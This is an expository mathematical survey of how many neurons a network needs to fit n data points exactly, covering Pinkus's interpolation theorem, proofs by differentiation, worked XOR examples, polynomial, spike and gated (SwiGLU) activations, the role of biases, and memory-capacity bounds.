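In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech build the matrix one column at a time. They allow the network an output bias, a constant added to the final sum, which supplies a column of ones before there are any neurons, as the constant used by Sartori and Antsaklis does. They then add neurons one by one, choosing each so that its outputs on the data are not a linear combination of the existing columns. If no such neuron existed at some stage, every network's values on the data would lie in the span of the existing columns, and networks could not approximate a continuous function whose values on the data lie outside that span. With n + 1 data points, the process therefore continues until there are n neurons and n + 1 independent columns.

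In this version, n neurons and an output bias fit n + 1 points. The saving of one neuron comes entirely from the bias, an extra adjustable number outside the hidden layer. Petersen and Zech also relax Pinkus's assumption that the activation is continuous. Their version allows the same activations with jumps as the approximation theorem it relies on.

### A proof by differentiation

Constantinescu and Popescu start from the same supposed dependence but do not use the approximation theorem. Assume first that σ has derivatives of every order, and differentiate the equation k times with respect to λ. Each differentiation brings down a factor t_i:

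μ₁t₁^k σ^(k)(λt₁ + b) + … + μ_n t_n^k σ^(k)(λt_n + b) = 0.

Setting λ = 0 makes the derivative the same in every term, so it moves outside the sum:

σ^(k)(b) · (μ₁t₁^k + … + μ_n t_n^k) = 0 for every b.

Since σ is not a polynomial, its k-th derivative differs from zero at some bias b. Dividing by it leaves

μ₁t₁^k + … + μ_n t_n^k = 0 for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

These are n linear equations for the n numbers μ_i. Their coefficients, the powers of t₁, …, t_n, form a Vandermonde matrix, whose determinant is the product of all the differences t_j − t_i with i < j. For t = 0, 1, 2, 3, the product is 1·2·3·1·2·1 = 12. The determinant is not zero because the t_i are distinct, so all the μ_i must be zero, and there is no dependence.

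We can also prove the last step without determinants. Adding multiples of the n equations shows that μ₁p(t₁) + … + μ_n p(t_n) = 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most n − 1. For each i, we can choose p to be zero at all the points except t_i. Then only the term μ_i p(t_i) remains, so μ_i must be zero.

If σ is not smooth, Constantinescu and Popescu replace it with a smoothed version, a blend of its shifted copies. The dependence holds for every bias b, so blending it over different biases gives the same equation, with the same μ_i, for the smoothed version. The proof uses the derivatives only up to order n − 1, so it fails only if every smoothed version is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2. But then σ, as a limit of such polynomials, would also be a polynomial of degree at most n − 2 (except perhaps on a set of zero length). The number of data points bounds the degrees from the start,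 whereas Leshno and colleagues needed Baire's theorem to find a common bound.

This proof assumes less than Pinkus's. The activation need not be continuous, only integrable on bounded intervals, and for a given n it may be a polynomial of degree at least n − 1. For instance, neurons with a squaring activation can fit any labels at three distinct points. But with a single input, a network whose activation is a polynomial of degree d cannot fit arbitrary labels at more than d + 1 points, so only a non-polynomial activation works for every n.

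### XOR with one direction

The XOR data have the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The direction w = (1, 2) separates these points, since t = u + 2v takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Take the same four neurons as before, ReLU(t + 1), ReLU(t), ReLU(t − 1) and ReLU(t − 2), whose thresholds in Pinkus's convention are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their triangular matrix gives the equations

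c₁ = 0, 2c₁ + c₂ = 1, 3c₁ + 2c₂ + c₃ = 1 and 4c₁ + 3c₂ + 2c₃ + c₄ = 0.

Solving them in this order gives c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1, c₃ = −1 and c₄ = −1. The network is

f = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), with t = u + 2v.

Its values at the four points are 0 − 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 and 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, as required. The first neuron has output weight zero, so we can remove it. This leaves three neurons for four points, as in Petersen and Zech's version, with an output bias that is zero in this example.

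The recipe works for any data. We sort the projected points so that t₁ < t₂ < … < t_n and use the n neurons ReLU(t − t₁ + 1), ReLU(t − t₁), ReLU(t − t₂), …, ReLU(t − t_{n−1}). The first neuron is positive at every point, and each neuron ReLU(t − t_k) is zero up to t_k and positive from t_{k+1} on. The matrix is therefore triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the gaps between neighbouring points. This proves Pinkus's theorem for ReLU without universal approximation or derivatives. If the first output weight is zero, as in the XOR example, each of the others is the change in slope at one data point. Plotted against t, the XOR network has slope 1, then 0, then −1, so these weights are 1, −1 and −1.

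A smooth activation can use the same direction. Let σ be the exponential function, set all the biases to zero and choose λ = 0, ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2. The four neurons then compute 1, 2^t, 4^t and 8^t. On the data, these are the powers of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the hidden-layer matrix is itself a Vandermonde matrix. Solving the equations gives

f = (8^t − 15·4^t + 62·2^t − 48)/24.

At t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the numerator is 0, 24, 24 and 0, so the network again has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. The exponential and ReLU networks agree on the data but not elsewhere. At the new input (0, 2), where t = 4, the exponential network gives 50 and the ReLU network gives −1.

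### Several outputs from the same neurons

The hidden neurons in these constructions depend on the data points but not on the labels. If each data point has several labels, the same neurons can therefore serve all of them, with separate output weights for each output. The equation Hc = y becomes HC = Y, where Y has one column of labels for each output and C has one column of output weights. Sartori and Antsaklis already wrote their method in this form. With the four ReLU neurons above, for example:

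| Output | Labels at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Output weights c₁, …, c₄ |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, −1, −1 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |

XOR and AND together add two binary digits, with XOR giving the last digit of the sum and AND giving the carry. A separate network for each output would also work, but three outputs would then take twelve neurons instead of four. With a shared hidden layer, each additional output needs n more output weights but no more neurons.

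### Distinct inputs as the only condition on the data

The theorem requires only that the data points be distinct. They may lie on a line, form a grid or form clusters, so the general position that Nilsson and Baum assumed is unnecessary. Two points may be extremely close and have very different labels, although the network must then be very steep between them. No function can fit the same input with two different labels, but if an input is repeated with the same label, the theorem applies once the duplicate is removed.

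The hidden layer need not depend on the labels, but with two or more inputs it must depend on the points. Suppose that one fixed layer of n neurons, with n at least 2 and a continuous activation, had an invertible matrix H for every set of n distinct points. Now suppose two of the points swap places, moving continuously without meeting each other or any other point. This swaps two rows of H, which reverses the sign of its determinant. Since the determinant changes continuously, it must be zero at some moment during the swap, while the points are still distinct. At that moment the layer cannot fit every choice of labels, which contradicts the assumption. This is the Mairhuber–Curtis theorem from approximation theory. On a line, two points cannot swap places without meeting, and a fixed layer can work. For example, n exponential neurons with different hidden weights have an invertible matrix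 at any n distinct numbers.

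## Which activations satisfy the condition, and what fails without it

The function (u − v)² takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four XOR points, so a single neuron with the activation t² solves XOR. Pinkus's theorem still excludes t², as it does every polynomial, because the theorem requires one fixed activation to work for every dataset. Some polynomial can fit any single dataset. The proof of the theorem projects the n points onto n different numbers t₁, …, t_n. A polynomial σ of degree at most n − 1 takes the value y_i at each t_i, so one neuron with activation σ fits the data. Once there are enough points, the same polynomial can no longer fit every dataset, however many neurons the network has.

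### How many points a polynomial activation can fit

Let σ be a polynomial of degree p. If we multiply out σ(w·x + b), we get a combination of products of powers of the inputs, with total degree at most p. For two inputs and p = 2, these products are 1, u, v, u², uv and v². For d inputs there are

C(d + p, p) = (d + 1)(d + 2)⋯(d + p)/p!

of them, including the constant 1. As Leshno and colleagues note, networks with this activation produce all polynomials of degree at most p and nothing else. The rank of the hidden-layer matrix is therefore at most C(d + p, p), and no network can fit arbitrary labels at more points than that. Constantinescu and Popescu give the same argument, but their sum leaves out the constant, so their limit is one too low. For t² and one input it would be two points, although squaring neurons can fit any labels at three.

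The limit grows quickly with the number of inputs. For t², it is 3 points with one input, 6 with two and 308,505 with 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 70,000 images of that size, so the limit alone does not rule out fitting all of them with arbitrary labels using squaring neurons.

Whether squaring neurons can interpolate also depends on where the points lie. If six points lie on the circle u² + v² = 1, then u² + v² − 1 is zero at all of them, so the six products are linearly dependent there and the rank is at most 5. Squaring neurons also cannot fit arbitrary values at four points on a straight line, because every network is a quadratic in one variable along that line.

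| Number of distinct points | Can neurons of degree p fit all labels? |
|---|---|
| at most p + 1 | always |
| from p + 2 to C(d + p, p) | only if the points are well placed |
| more than C(d + p, p) | never |

With one input, the middle row is empty. With more inputs, generic data are well placed, but real data may not be generic. Consider the parity of three binary inputs u, v and z, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. There are eight points and C(5, 2) = 10 products, but u² = u for binary inputs, so only seven of the products differ on the data, one fewer than the number of points: 1, u, v, z, uv, uz and vz.

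At the eight points, no network of squaring neurons approximates parity better than the constant function ½, which has an error of ½ at each point. Adding a function's values at the four points with an even number of ones and subtracting its values at the other four gives zero for each of the seven products, and therefore for every network of squaring neurons. The same calculation gives −4 for parity. If a network is within ε of parity at all eight points, the two results differ by at most 8ε, so ε is at least ½. But Hutter points out that one neuron with the activation sin² can compute XOR. The neuron sin²(π(u + v + z)/2) computes the parity of three inputs, and the same formula works for any number of inputs.

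### Activations with jumps, and the spike

A later survey, *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), found only one general interpolation theorem for arbitrary activations, Pinkus's. However, σ need not be continuous for either approximation or interpolation. For approximation, Leshno and colleagues require only that σ is bounded on every bounded interval and that its points of discontinuity, together with their limit points, have total length zero. σ need not have a limit on either side of a discontinuity. For interpolation, Constantinescu and Popescu require only that σ is integrable on bounded intervals, so their theorem covers 1/√|t| (set to 0 at t = 0), which is unbounded near 0.

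A simple jump even makes approximation easier to prove. Suppose σ has different left-hand and right-hand limits at 0. If λ is positive and very small, then on a bounded interval σ(λt) is close to the left-hand limit for negative t and to the right-hand limit for positive t. The neuron is therefore almost a step function, and sums of steps approximate any continuous function on the interval.

For discontinuous activations, however, "not a polynomial" is too weak a condition. The theorem of Leshno and colleagues requires that σ differ from every polynomial on more than a set of zero length. The spike activation shows why:

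σ(t) = 1 if t = 0, and σ(t) = 0 otherwise.

The function σ that equals 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else is not a polynomial, but it equals the zero polynomial except at one point. Networks with this activation can still fit any n distinct data points exactly. Some direction w gives the points different values t_i = w·x_i. For j = 1, …, n, the neuron σ(w·x − t_j) outputs 1 at data point j and 0 at all the others. The hidden-layer matrix is therefore the identity, and the network fits the data when the output weights are the labels.

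Networks of spikes cannot approximate continuous functions in general. A neuron with nonzero weights is zero except on a single hyperplane (a single point if there is one input), and a neuron with zero weights is constant. Every network of spikes therefore equals a constant outside finitely many hyperplanes. On the interval from 0 to 1, no such network approximates g(x) = x with a uniform error below ½.

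A narrow, tent-shaped continuous activation could also serve as a lookup table, but smaller hidden weights would widen the tents until they overlapped, and overlapping tents can approximate a curve. Rescaling the input leaves a spike unchanged, since σ(λt) = σ(t) for every nonzero λ. So without continuity, a network can have the interpolation property but lack universal approximation. Universal approximation still implies interpolation even without continuity, because the proof does not use the continuity of σ.

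### What the bias contributes

Leshno and colleagues use the sine to show that their theorem fails without biases. Since sin(−t) = −sin t, a sum of terms c_j sin(w_j x) changes sign when x does. Its values at 1 and −1 are opposite, so it can't equal 1 at both points, however many neurons it has. With a bias, one neuron is enough, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x has the same value at both points. Tanh is also an odd function, so it fails in the same way without biases.

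Without biases, other activations fail on other data. Doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so the network cannot equal 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2. For GELU, σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, so f(x) − f(−x) is proportional to x for a network f with a single input variable. If such a network equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, its values at x = 2 and x = −2 must differ by 2, so they cannot both be 0.

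The exponential function, however, needs no bias. Since e^(t+b) = e^b·e^t, a bias only multiplies the neuron's output by a constant, which the output weight can do as well. The proof by differentiation shows why the exponential and the sine differ. For each k from 0 to n − 1, it requires a bias at which the k-th derivative of σ is not zero. Without a bias, these derivatives must all be nonzero at 0. The exponential's derivatives there all equal 1, but the sine's even-order derivatives are zero.

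A network without biases can work as if it had them if every data point has an extra coordinate equal to 1, because the weight on that coordinate acts as a bias.

### Weights of length one

If σ is not mean-periodic, the hidden weight vectors can all be unit vectors (Theorem 5.1). Shifted copies of σ are then enough for approximation on a line. The only change to the proof is that every neuron gets the same unit weight vector w, chosen to separate the data points, and only the biases differ.

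Ismailov (2022), in *Approximation error of single hidden layer neural networks with fixed weights*, lists equivalent definitions of mean-periodic functions. According to one of them, some fixed arrangement of positive and negative mass, not zero everywhere and confined to a bounded interval, totals zero against every shifted copy of the function. For a function with period a, the masses 1 and −1 at a distance a are such an arrangement. For the sine there is one with three masses:

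sin(t + 1) − 2 cos(1)·sin t + sin(t − 1) = 0 for every t.

With one input, every network of sine neurons with weights 1 and −1 therefore satisfies f(1) − 2 cos(1)·f(0) + f(−1) = 0. No such network can fit the labels 0, 1 and 0 at −1, 0 and 1, because the left side would be −2 cos(1), or about −1.08. The exponential is not periodic, but it is also mean-periodic because e^(t+1) − e·e^t = 0 for every t.

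Letting the weights vary slightly removes the problem. *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* shows that for any continuous non-polynomial activation, it is enough if the allowed weight scales include a sequence converging to a finite limit. Sine neurons with weights between 0.99 and 1.01 can therefore fit any labels. A second input can provide the same variation. If the data lie on a line in the plane, a weight of length 1 at an angle θ to the line acts along it like a weight of cos θ, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

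Besides tanh and the logistic function, Ismailov names the Gaussian bell curve as an activation that is not mean-periodic. ReLU and GELU are unbounded, so the criterion for bounded activations with a limit on one side does not apply to them directly. But for both, the difference σ(t) − σ(t − 1) is bounded and tends to 0 on the left and to 1 on the right. Any nonzero measure that integrated to zero against every shift of σ would also do so against every shift of this difference, which the criterion rules out. The clause therefore covers ReLU and GELU.

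### Polynomial activations in deep networks

A network with L hidden layers and a polynomial activation of degree p can produce polynomials of degree p^L, because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. Constantinescu and Popescu use this to show that networks of unlimited depth can interpolate any data if σ is not affine, meaning not of the form at + b. An affine activation fails at any depth, because a composition of affine functions is affine.

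The construction uses n separate chains of neurons, in which each neuron feeds only one neuron in the next layer. A chain of L layers applies σ L times, so it acts as one neuron whose activation is a polynomial of degree p^L, where p is the degree of σ. As the proof by differentiation showed, n neurons can fit any n points if their activation has degree at least n − 1. For σ(t) = t², ten layers are enough to fit 1,000 points, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A million points require twenty layers in this construction.

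The three-bit parity function, which no single layer of squaring neurons could approximate better than a constant, needs only three neurons in two layers. The first layer computes (u − v)² and z². The second computes the square of their difference:

((u − v)² − z²)².

The first term is the XOR of u and v, the second equals z, and the squared difference is the XOR of the two.

For approximation, Constantinescu and Popescu prove that if σ is continuous, networks of unlimited depth can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region if and only if σ is not affine. For a polynomial activation, the depth has to grow with the required accuracy or the number of data points, because any fixed depth bounds the degree and the counting argument applies again. A non-polynomial activation needs only one hidden layer for all of these tasks.

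### GELU, SiLU and hard swish

Several activations in current use have the form t·F(t), where F(t) is the probability that a random threshold is at most t. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) derives this form as the average output of a neuron that passes on its input t if t is above the threshold and outputs 0 otherwise.

| Distribution of the threshold | Activation | Formula |
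|---|---|---|
| always 0 | ReLU | the larger of 0 and t |
| standard normal | GELU | t·Φ(t) |
| logistic | SiLU (sigmoid linear unit), or Swish | t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) |
| uniform between −3 and 3 | hard swish | 0 up to −3, t(t + 3)/6 from −3 to 3, then t |

SiLU and hard swish are continuous and, like ReLU and GELU, are not polynomials, so Pinkus's theorem applies to them too. Each has the form tF(t), where F(t) tends to 1 as t → ∞ and to 0 as t → −∞. No polynomial p has these limits, because if p(t)/t tends to 1 as t → ∞, then p(t) = t + c for some constant c, and p(t)/t also tends to 1 as t → −∞.

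Hard swish satisfies the condition only because of its behaviour outside the interval from −3 to 3, since it is exactly quadratic inside. Rossi trained an MLP-Mixer, a deep network for classifying images, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With hard swish, 99.3% of the neurons' inputs fell inside the quadratic interval, and average test accuracy over five runs was 48.3%, compared with 49.2% for ReLU and 50.9% for GELU. If all the neurons' inputs stayed in that interval, a network with one hidden layer would have the same limits as a network of squaring neurons. The MLP-Mixer has many layers, and it scored less than three points lower with hard swish than with GELU, so this result does not show that a nearly quadratic activation severely limits a deep network.

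### Gated units

Many language models do not use neurons of the form σ(w·x + b) in their feed-forward blocks, the parts that most resemble a network with one hidden layer. They use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums of the input after applying an activation to one of them:

σ(w·x + b)·(v·x + a).

Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several gated units, including SwiGLU, in which σ is SiLU, and GEGLU, in which σ is GELU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) calls SwiGLU a standard component of open models, citing Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) counts 2d + 3 parameters in a gated unit with biases and one output, compared with d + 2 in an ordinary neuron.

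Pinkus's theorem does not literally apply to gated units, because an ordinary neuron depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, while a gated unit generally depends on two. But if the units have biases, setting the second factor's weights v to 0 and its bias a to 1 turns a gated unit into the ordinary neuron σ(w·x + b), so n gated units can fit any n points. Similarly, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* that a SwiGLU unit could approximate a GELU neuron to within about 0.01 if its second factor had a bias.

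Shazeer's versions for language models omit the biases, however, as do all the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models examined by Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. Shi and Fu recover a block's hidden weights from its outputs, partly by comparing its responses to x and −x. Since SiLU(t) − SiLU(−t) = t, a block f of bias-free SwiGLU units with output weights c_j satisfies

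f(x) + f(−x) = Σ c_j (w_j·x)(v_j·x).

The right-hand side no longer contains the activation and is a quadratic expression. With one input, it equals Kx² for some constant K. If the points 1, −1, 2 and −2 all have the label 1, the first two require K = 2 and the other two require 4K = 2. No number of bias-free SwiGLU units can therefore fit these labels, although four ordinary SiLU neurons with biases can.

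The same identity strengthens a result of Yang and colleagues, who prove that no single bias-free SwiGLU unit equals a GELU neuron, because in a fixed direction the unit grows quadratically and the neuron only linearly. They leave open whether a sum of several units could equal the neuron. For GELU, σ(t) + σ(−t) is about 0.683 at t = 1 and 1.909 at t = 2. For any sum of bias-free SwiGLU units, the second value would be four times the first, so no number of them reproduces the neuron exactly.

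Gated units can also do something that ordinary smooth neurons cannot. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves that two SwiGLU units produce a square exactly:

SiLU(t)·t + SiLU(−t)·(−t) = t².

If the activations are applied to u and −u, with second factors v and −v respectively, the sum is exactly uv. The earlier network of four exponential neurons, with output weights of 25 and −25, only approximated this product.

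On most data, the missing biases are no obstacle to an exact fit. If no data point is zero and no two points are opposites, n bias-free SwiGLU units can fit any labels at n distinct points. To prove this, suppose that numbers μ_i total zero against every unit:

Σ μ_i SiLU(λt_i)(v·x_i) = 0 for all λ and v, where t_i = w·x_i.

Choose w so that the squares t_i² are all different and none is zero. Then differentiate 2k times with respect to λ and set λ = 0. The derivatives of SiLU at 0 of order 2, 4, 6 and so on are not zero, so

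Σ μ_i (v·x_i) t_i^(2k) = 0 for k = 1, …, n.

The Vandermonde argument, applied to the numbers t_i², gives μ_i(v·x_i) = 0 for every i and every v. Since x_i is not zero, μ_i must be zero. So there is no dependence, and we can choose n units whose matrix is invertible. Adding an input fixed at 1 ensures both conditions on the data, because then no point is zero or the opposite of another.

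## How few neurons can fit n data points

Pinkus's theorem uses one hidden neuron for each data point. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so the network has n(d + 2) parameters but only n equations to satisfy. For example, CIFAR-10, a set of colour images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so d is 3,072. With one output, Pinkus's network has 50,000 × 3,074 parameters, or about 154 million, to fit 50,000 labels.

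To manage with fewer than n neurons, a network has to adapt its hidden weights to the labels, which Pinkus's construction does not do.

### Memory capacity

The memory capacity of an architecture is the largest number of generic data points that it can fit with arbitrary labels. Data are generic if they lie outside a certain set of zero volume. Madden and Thrampoulidis require this set to consist of zeros of a function that has a convergent power series around every point and is nonzero somewhere. Points drawn from a normal distribution avoid any such set with probability one.

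Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* distinguishes the generic case from the worst and the best case. For example, a straight line that separates two classes of points in the plane can produce every two-class labelling of any two distinct points and of any three points that are not collinear, but of no set of four. Its capacity is therefore 2 in the worst case and 3 for generic points. It is also 3 in the best case, where we may choose the points. Statisticians call the best-case number the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

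### A lower bound from counting parameters

Madden and Thrampoulidis conclude that if the activation is continuously differentiable and m(d + 2) < n, the network fails to fit almost every list of n labels, wherever the data points lie. With the data points fixed, the n outputs are a function of the m(d + 2) parameters, and the derivative of this function is a matrix with n rows and m(d + 2) columns. If there are fewer columns than rows, its rank is below n everywhere. By Sard's theorem, a continuously differentiable function maps the points where its derivative has rank below n onto a set of zero volume, so the lists of labels the network can fit have zero volume. For example, one neuron with one input has three parameters, so its possible outputs at four points form at most a three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space.

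An exact fit of arbitrary labels for the CIFAR-10 images needs at least 17 neurons. Sixteen neurons have 49,184 parameters, which is too few, and 17 have 52,258.

Continuity is not enough for this argument, because a continuous curve can fill a square, as Peano showed. The bound still holds for ReLU, despite its corner. The signs of w_j·x_i + b_j divide the parameter space into finitely many regions, and in each region the outputs are polynomials in the parameters. Sard's theorem applies to each of these polynomial functions, and a finite union of sets of zero volume has zero volume.

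The bound applies only to exact fits. Sontag points out that a single sine neuron, sin(λt), whose only adjustable weight is λ, can come as close as desired to any labels between −1 and 1 at certain points, such as 1, √2 and √3. This works for any number of points, provided that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others, but λ may have to be very large.

### Step neurons and sigmoids

Eric Baum showed in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) that a network of about the size of this bound is enough for two-valued labels. If the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, then n/d step neurons, rounded up, can produce every such labelling. For the images, this is 17 neurons. Baum also describes labellings that no smaller network of this kind can produce.

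Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, explain the idea with a slightly larger network. Take d points with label 1. The hyperplane u·x = b through them contains no other data points, and neither does a thin slab around it. Two step neurons mark the slab:

step(u·x − b + τ) − step(u·x − b − τ).

For small τ, this equals 1 at the d chosen points and 0 at all the others. In the XOR data, the line u + v = 1 passes through both points with label 1, so the network step(u + v − ½) − step(u + v − 3/2) fits the data. If at most half of the labels are 1, about n/(2d) slabs of two neurons each are enough. Otherwise, the slabs cover the points with label 0, and one more neuron supplies a constant.

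Sontag does not assume general position and allows a constant in the output. In the worst case, m step neurons can then fit m + 1 points and no more. Sigmoid neurons can fit about twice as many, where a sigmoid is any function that has different limits at −∞ and +∞ and a nonzero derivative somewhere. With m of them, a network can produce every two-class labelling of any 2m distinct points. If the sigmoid is continuous, the network can also approximate any real labels at any 2m − 1 distinct points as closely as desired, so 25,001 neurons are enough to do this for any 50,000 distinct images.

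The gain in classification comes from the nearly straight part of the sigmoid. After the points are projected onto a line, one neuron with a tiny hidden weight is almost linear across all the data, while the other m − 1, with very large weights, act as steps. Their sum is a sawtooth with m slanted segments. Its sign can change once within each segment and once at each of the m − 1 jumps. That makes 2m − 1 changes, enough for 2m points with alternating classes. The parity of d binary inputs depends only on how many of them are 1, and this number takes d + 1 values with alternating labels. So (d + 1)/2 sigmoid neurons, rounded up, can classify parity.

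No upper limit on capacity holds for all sigmoids. Sontag notes that for some sigmoids, even very smooth ones, a single neuron can classify any number of points in every possible way. These functions are too complicated for practical use.

### ReLU networks with real labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with fewer parameters but still n neurons. As in the earlier ReLU recipe with a triangular matrix, all n neurons share one direction w, and one threshold lies just below each projected data point. Since w is counted only once, the network has d parameters in w, n thresholds and n output weights, or 2n + d in total. For the images, this is 103,072 parameters instead of 154 million.

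To reduce the number of neurons as well, Bubeck and colleagues adapt the slabs to ReLU. They show that 4n/d neurons, with n/d rounded up before multiplying, can fit any real labels on points in general position. Their building block is a difference of two neurons with almost equal weights:

[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)] / δ.

Since ReLU consists of two straight pieces, this difference equals v·x at every data point with u·x > b and 0 at every data point with u·x < b, if δ is small enough. Subtracting a copy with b replaced by b + τ from a copy with b replaced by b − τ gives a function that equals v·x at the data points inside a slab and 0 at those outside it. A slab made of step neurons outputs only 1, whereas this one outputs a linear function whose d coefficients can match d labels, so four neurons can fit d points.

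The published proof overlooks the case where the hyperplane in the middle of the slab passes through the origin. The d equations v·x_i = y_i then have no solution for some labels. Changing the bias of the first neuron by δa fixes this, because the slab then outputs v·x + a. For the images, the construction needs 68 neurons with about 209,000 parameters, four times the lower bound.

### From a full-rank derivative to an exact fit

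Madden and Thrampoulidis halve this count for activations such as tanh and GELU. If m is even and md ≥ 2n, a network with m neurons can fit any labels on n generic data points. For the images, the smallest such m is 34.

The proof starts with a network of half the final size. Fix the biases and output weights of its m/2 neurons, and write F(W) for the list of its n outputs on the data, where W stands for its md/2 hidden weights. Suppose that the derivative of F has rank n at some W₀. Small changes in the hidden weights can then move the outputs in every direction, and the network can produce every list of outputs close enough to F(W₀). For any labels y, there are therefore a small ε > 0 and hidden weights W near W₀ such that

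F(W) = F(W₀) + ε(y − F(W₀)).

Solving for y gives

y = (1/ε)·F(W) − ((1 − ε)/ε)·F(W₀).

The right-hand side is a single network with m neurons. Half of them have hidden weights W and the other half W₀, and the output weights include the factors 1/ε and −(1 − ε)/ε. Changing the hidden weights from W₀ to W only has to move the outputs slightly towards the labels, because the output weights magnify that change.

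For example, let the data points be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels −3 and 5, and let the activation be the exponential function. One neuron without a bias, exp(w·x), has the outputs exp(w₁) and exp(w₂). Both are positive, so no output weight can turn them into −3 and 5. At w = (0, 0) both outputs are 1, and the derivative has rank 2. With ε = 0.1, the outputs must move to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which requires w = (ln 0.6, ln 1.4). The network

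f(x) = 10·exp(w·x) − 9·exp(0·x)

then has the values 6 − 9 = −3 and 14 − 9 = 5.

The derivative of F has n rows and md/2 columns, so it can have rank n only if md ≥ 2n. Most of the proof shows that this condition is also sufficient for generic data. The rank depends on determinants that have convergent power series in the weights and the data. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume, so it is enough to show that one suitable determinant is nonzero somewhere.

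The activation must have a convergent power series around at least one point, and if it is a polynomial there, the polynomial's degree must be high enough. ReLU has degree at most one near every point except 0, so the theorem covers it only when n is no larger than d. For the images, the count of 34 neurons therefore applies to tanh or GELU, while the general-position count of 68 still applies to ReLU. With two inputs the theorem requires n neurons, as Pinkus's theorem does, and with one input it requires 2n, so it offers no improvement in low dimensions.

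| Activation | Labels | Data points | Hidden neurons for the images | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| continuous, not a polynomial | real | any distinct | 50,000 | 154 million |
| ReLU, one shared direction | real | any distinct | 50,000 | 103,072 |
| continuous sigmoid | real, approximate fit | any distinct | 25,001 | 77 million |
| step function | two-valued | general position | 17 | 52,000 |
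| ReLU | real | general position | 68 | 209,000 |
| tanh or GELU | real | generic | 34 | 105,000 |

Real images may not be generic. Their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the possible images form a finite set, which has zero volume. But Madden and Thrampoulidis suggest a test for any particular dataset, which is to draw W₀ at random, scale it down if necessary, and compute the rank of the derivative. If the rank is n, an exact fit exists for every choice of labels. For the images, the derivative would be a matrix with 50,000 rows and 52,224 columns.

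Pinkus's n hidden neurons are enough for any number of outputs, but a network with fewer than n has to adapt its hidden weights to all the labels at once, so the number of neurons it needs grows with the number of outputs. With ten outputs, one for each class, the images give 500,000 equations, and the lower bound rises from 17 neurons to 163. Ten separate networks of 34 neurons each, or 340 neurons in all, are enough for generic data.

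### Points on a line

The small neuron counts for ReLU depend on where the data points lie. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, place n points at equal distances along a line and label them alternately −1 and 1. Along the line, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each neuron adds at most one kink. To fit the labels, the output must alternately rise and fall, so its slope must change sign n − 2 times, which requires at least n − 2 neurons. For 50,000 points, the network needs at least 49,998 neurons, and Pinkus's theorem guarantees that 50,000 are enough.

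A ReLU network with 49,997 neurons and 3,072 inputs has more than 153 million parameters but cannot fit these 50,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues write that even simple networks with one hidden layer can represent any labels once they have more parameters than data points. Their claim holds for some architectures, such as their own with 2n + d parameters, but not for all.

If d is at least 2, a tiny random displacement of the points restores general position. For the 50,000 points with 3,072 coordinates, 68 ReLU neurons can then fit the labels, but their weights must grow without limit as the displacement shrinks. If the weights stayed bounded, some sequence of these networks would converge to a 68-neuron network that fits the original points on the line, which is impossible. With one input, every dataset lies on a line, and generic data are no easier to fit with ReLU neurons than the worst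 case.

All these counts allow for arbitrary labels, but a real dataset has one particular labelling, which may be much easier to fit. If a hyperplane separates two classes, a single step neuron can classify any number of points. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, extend this idea to classes with more complicated boundaries. They cover each class with balls, which may be large far from the other class but must be small near the boundary. The size of their network depends on the number of balls and the geometry of the classes, not directly on n. The network also gives shifted copies of an image the same output, so it could not fit arbitrary labels on a dataset that contains such copies.

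### More than one hidden layer

Two hidden layers with √n neurons each have n connections between them, so about 2√n neurons in total provide as many parameters as there are equations. Baum suggested in 1988 that two hidden layers with on the order of √n step neurons might be enough for two-class labels, under suitable restrictions on the data. Yun and colleagues prove that about 2√n ReLU neurons in each layer are enough for real labels, provided the points are distinct. For the images, two hidden layers of 448 neurons each are enough even in the worst case, where one hidden layer needs almost 50,000.

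Their construction uses pairs of ReLU neurons that act as one neuron with the hard tanh activation, which equals t between −1 and 1 and is constant on each side of this interval. After scaling, the labels also lie in this interval. Each hard tanh neuron in the second layer reproduces the labels of about √n points and outputs −1 or 1 at all the others. At each data point, one neuron outputs the label and the weights make the outputs of the other neurons add up to 1, so subtracting 1 from the total leaves the label.

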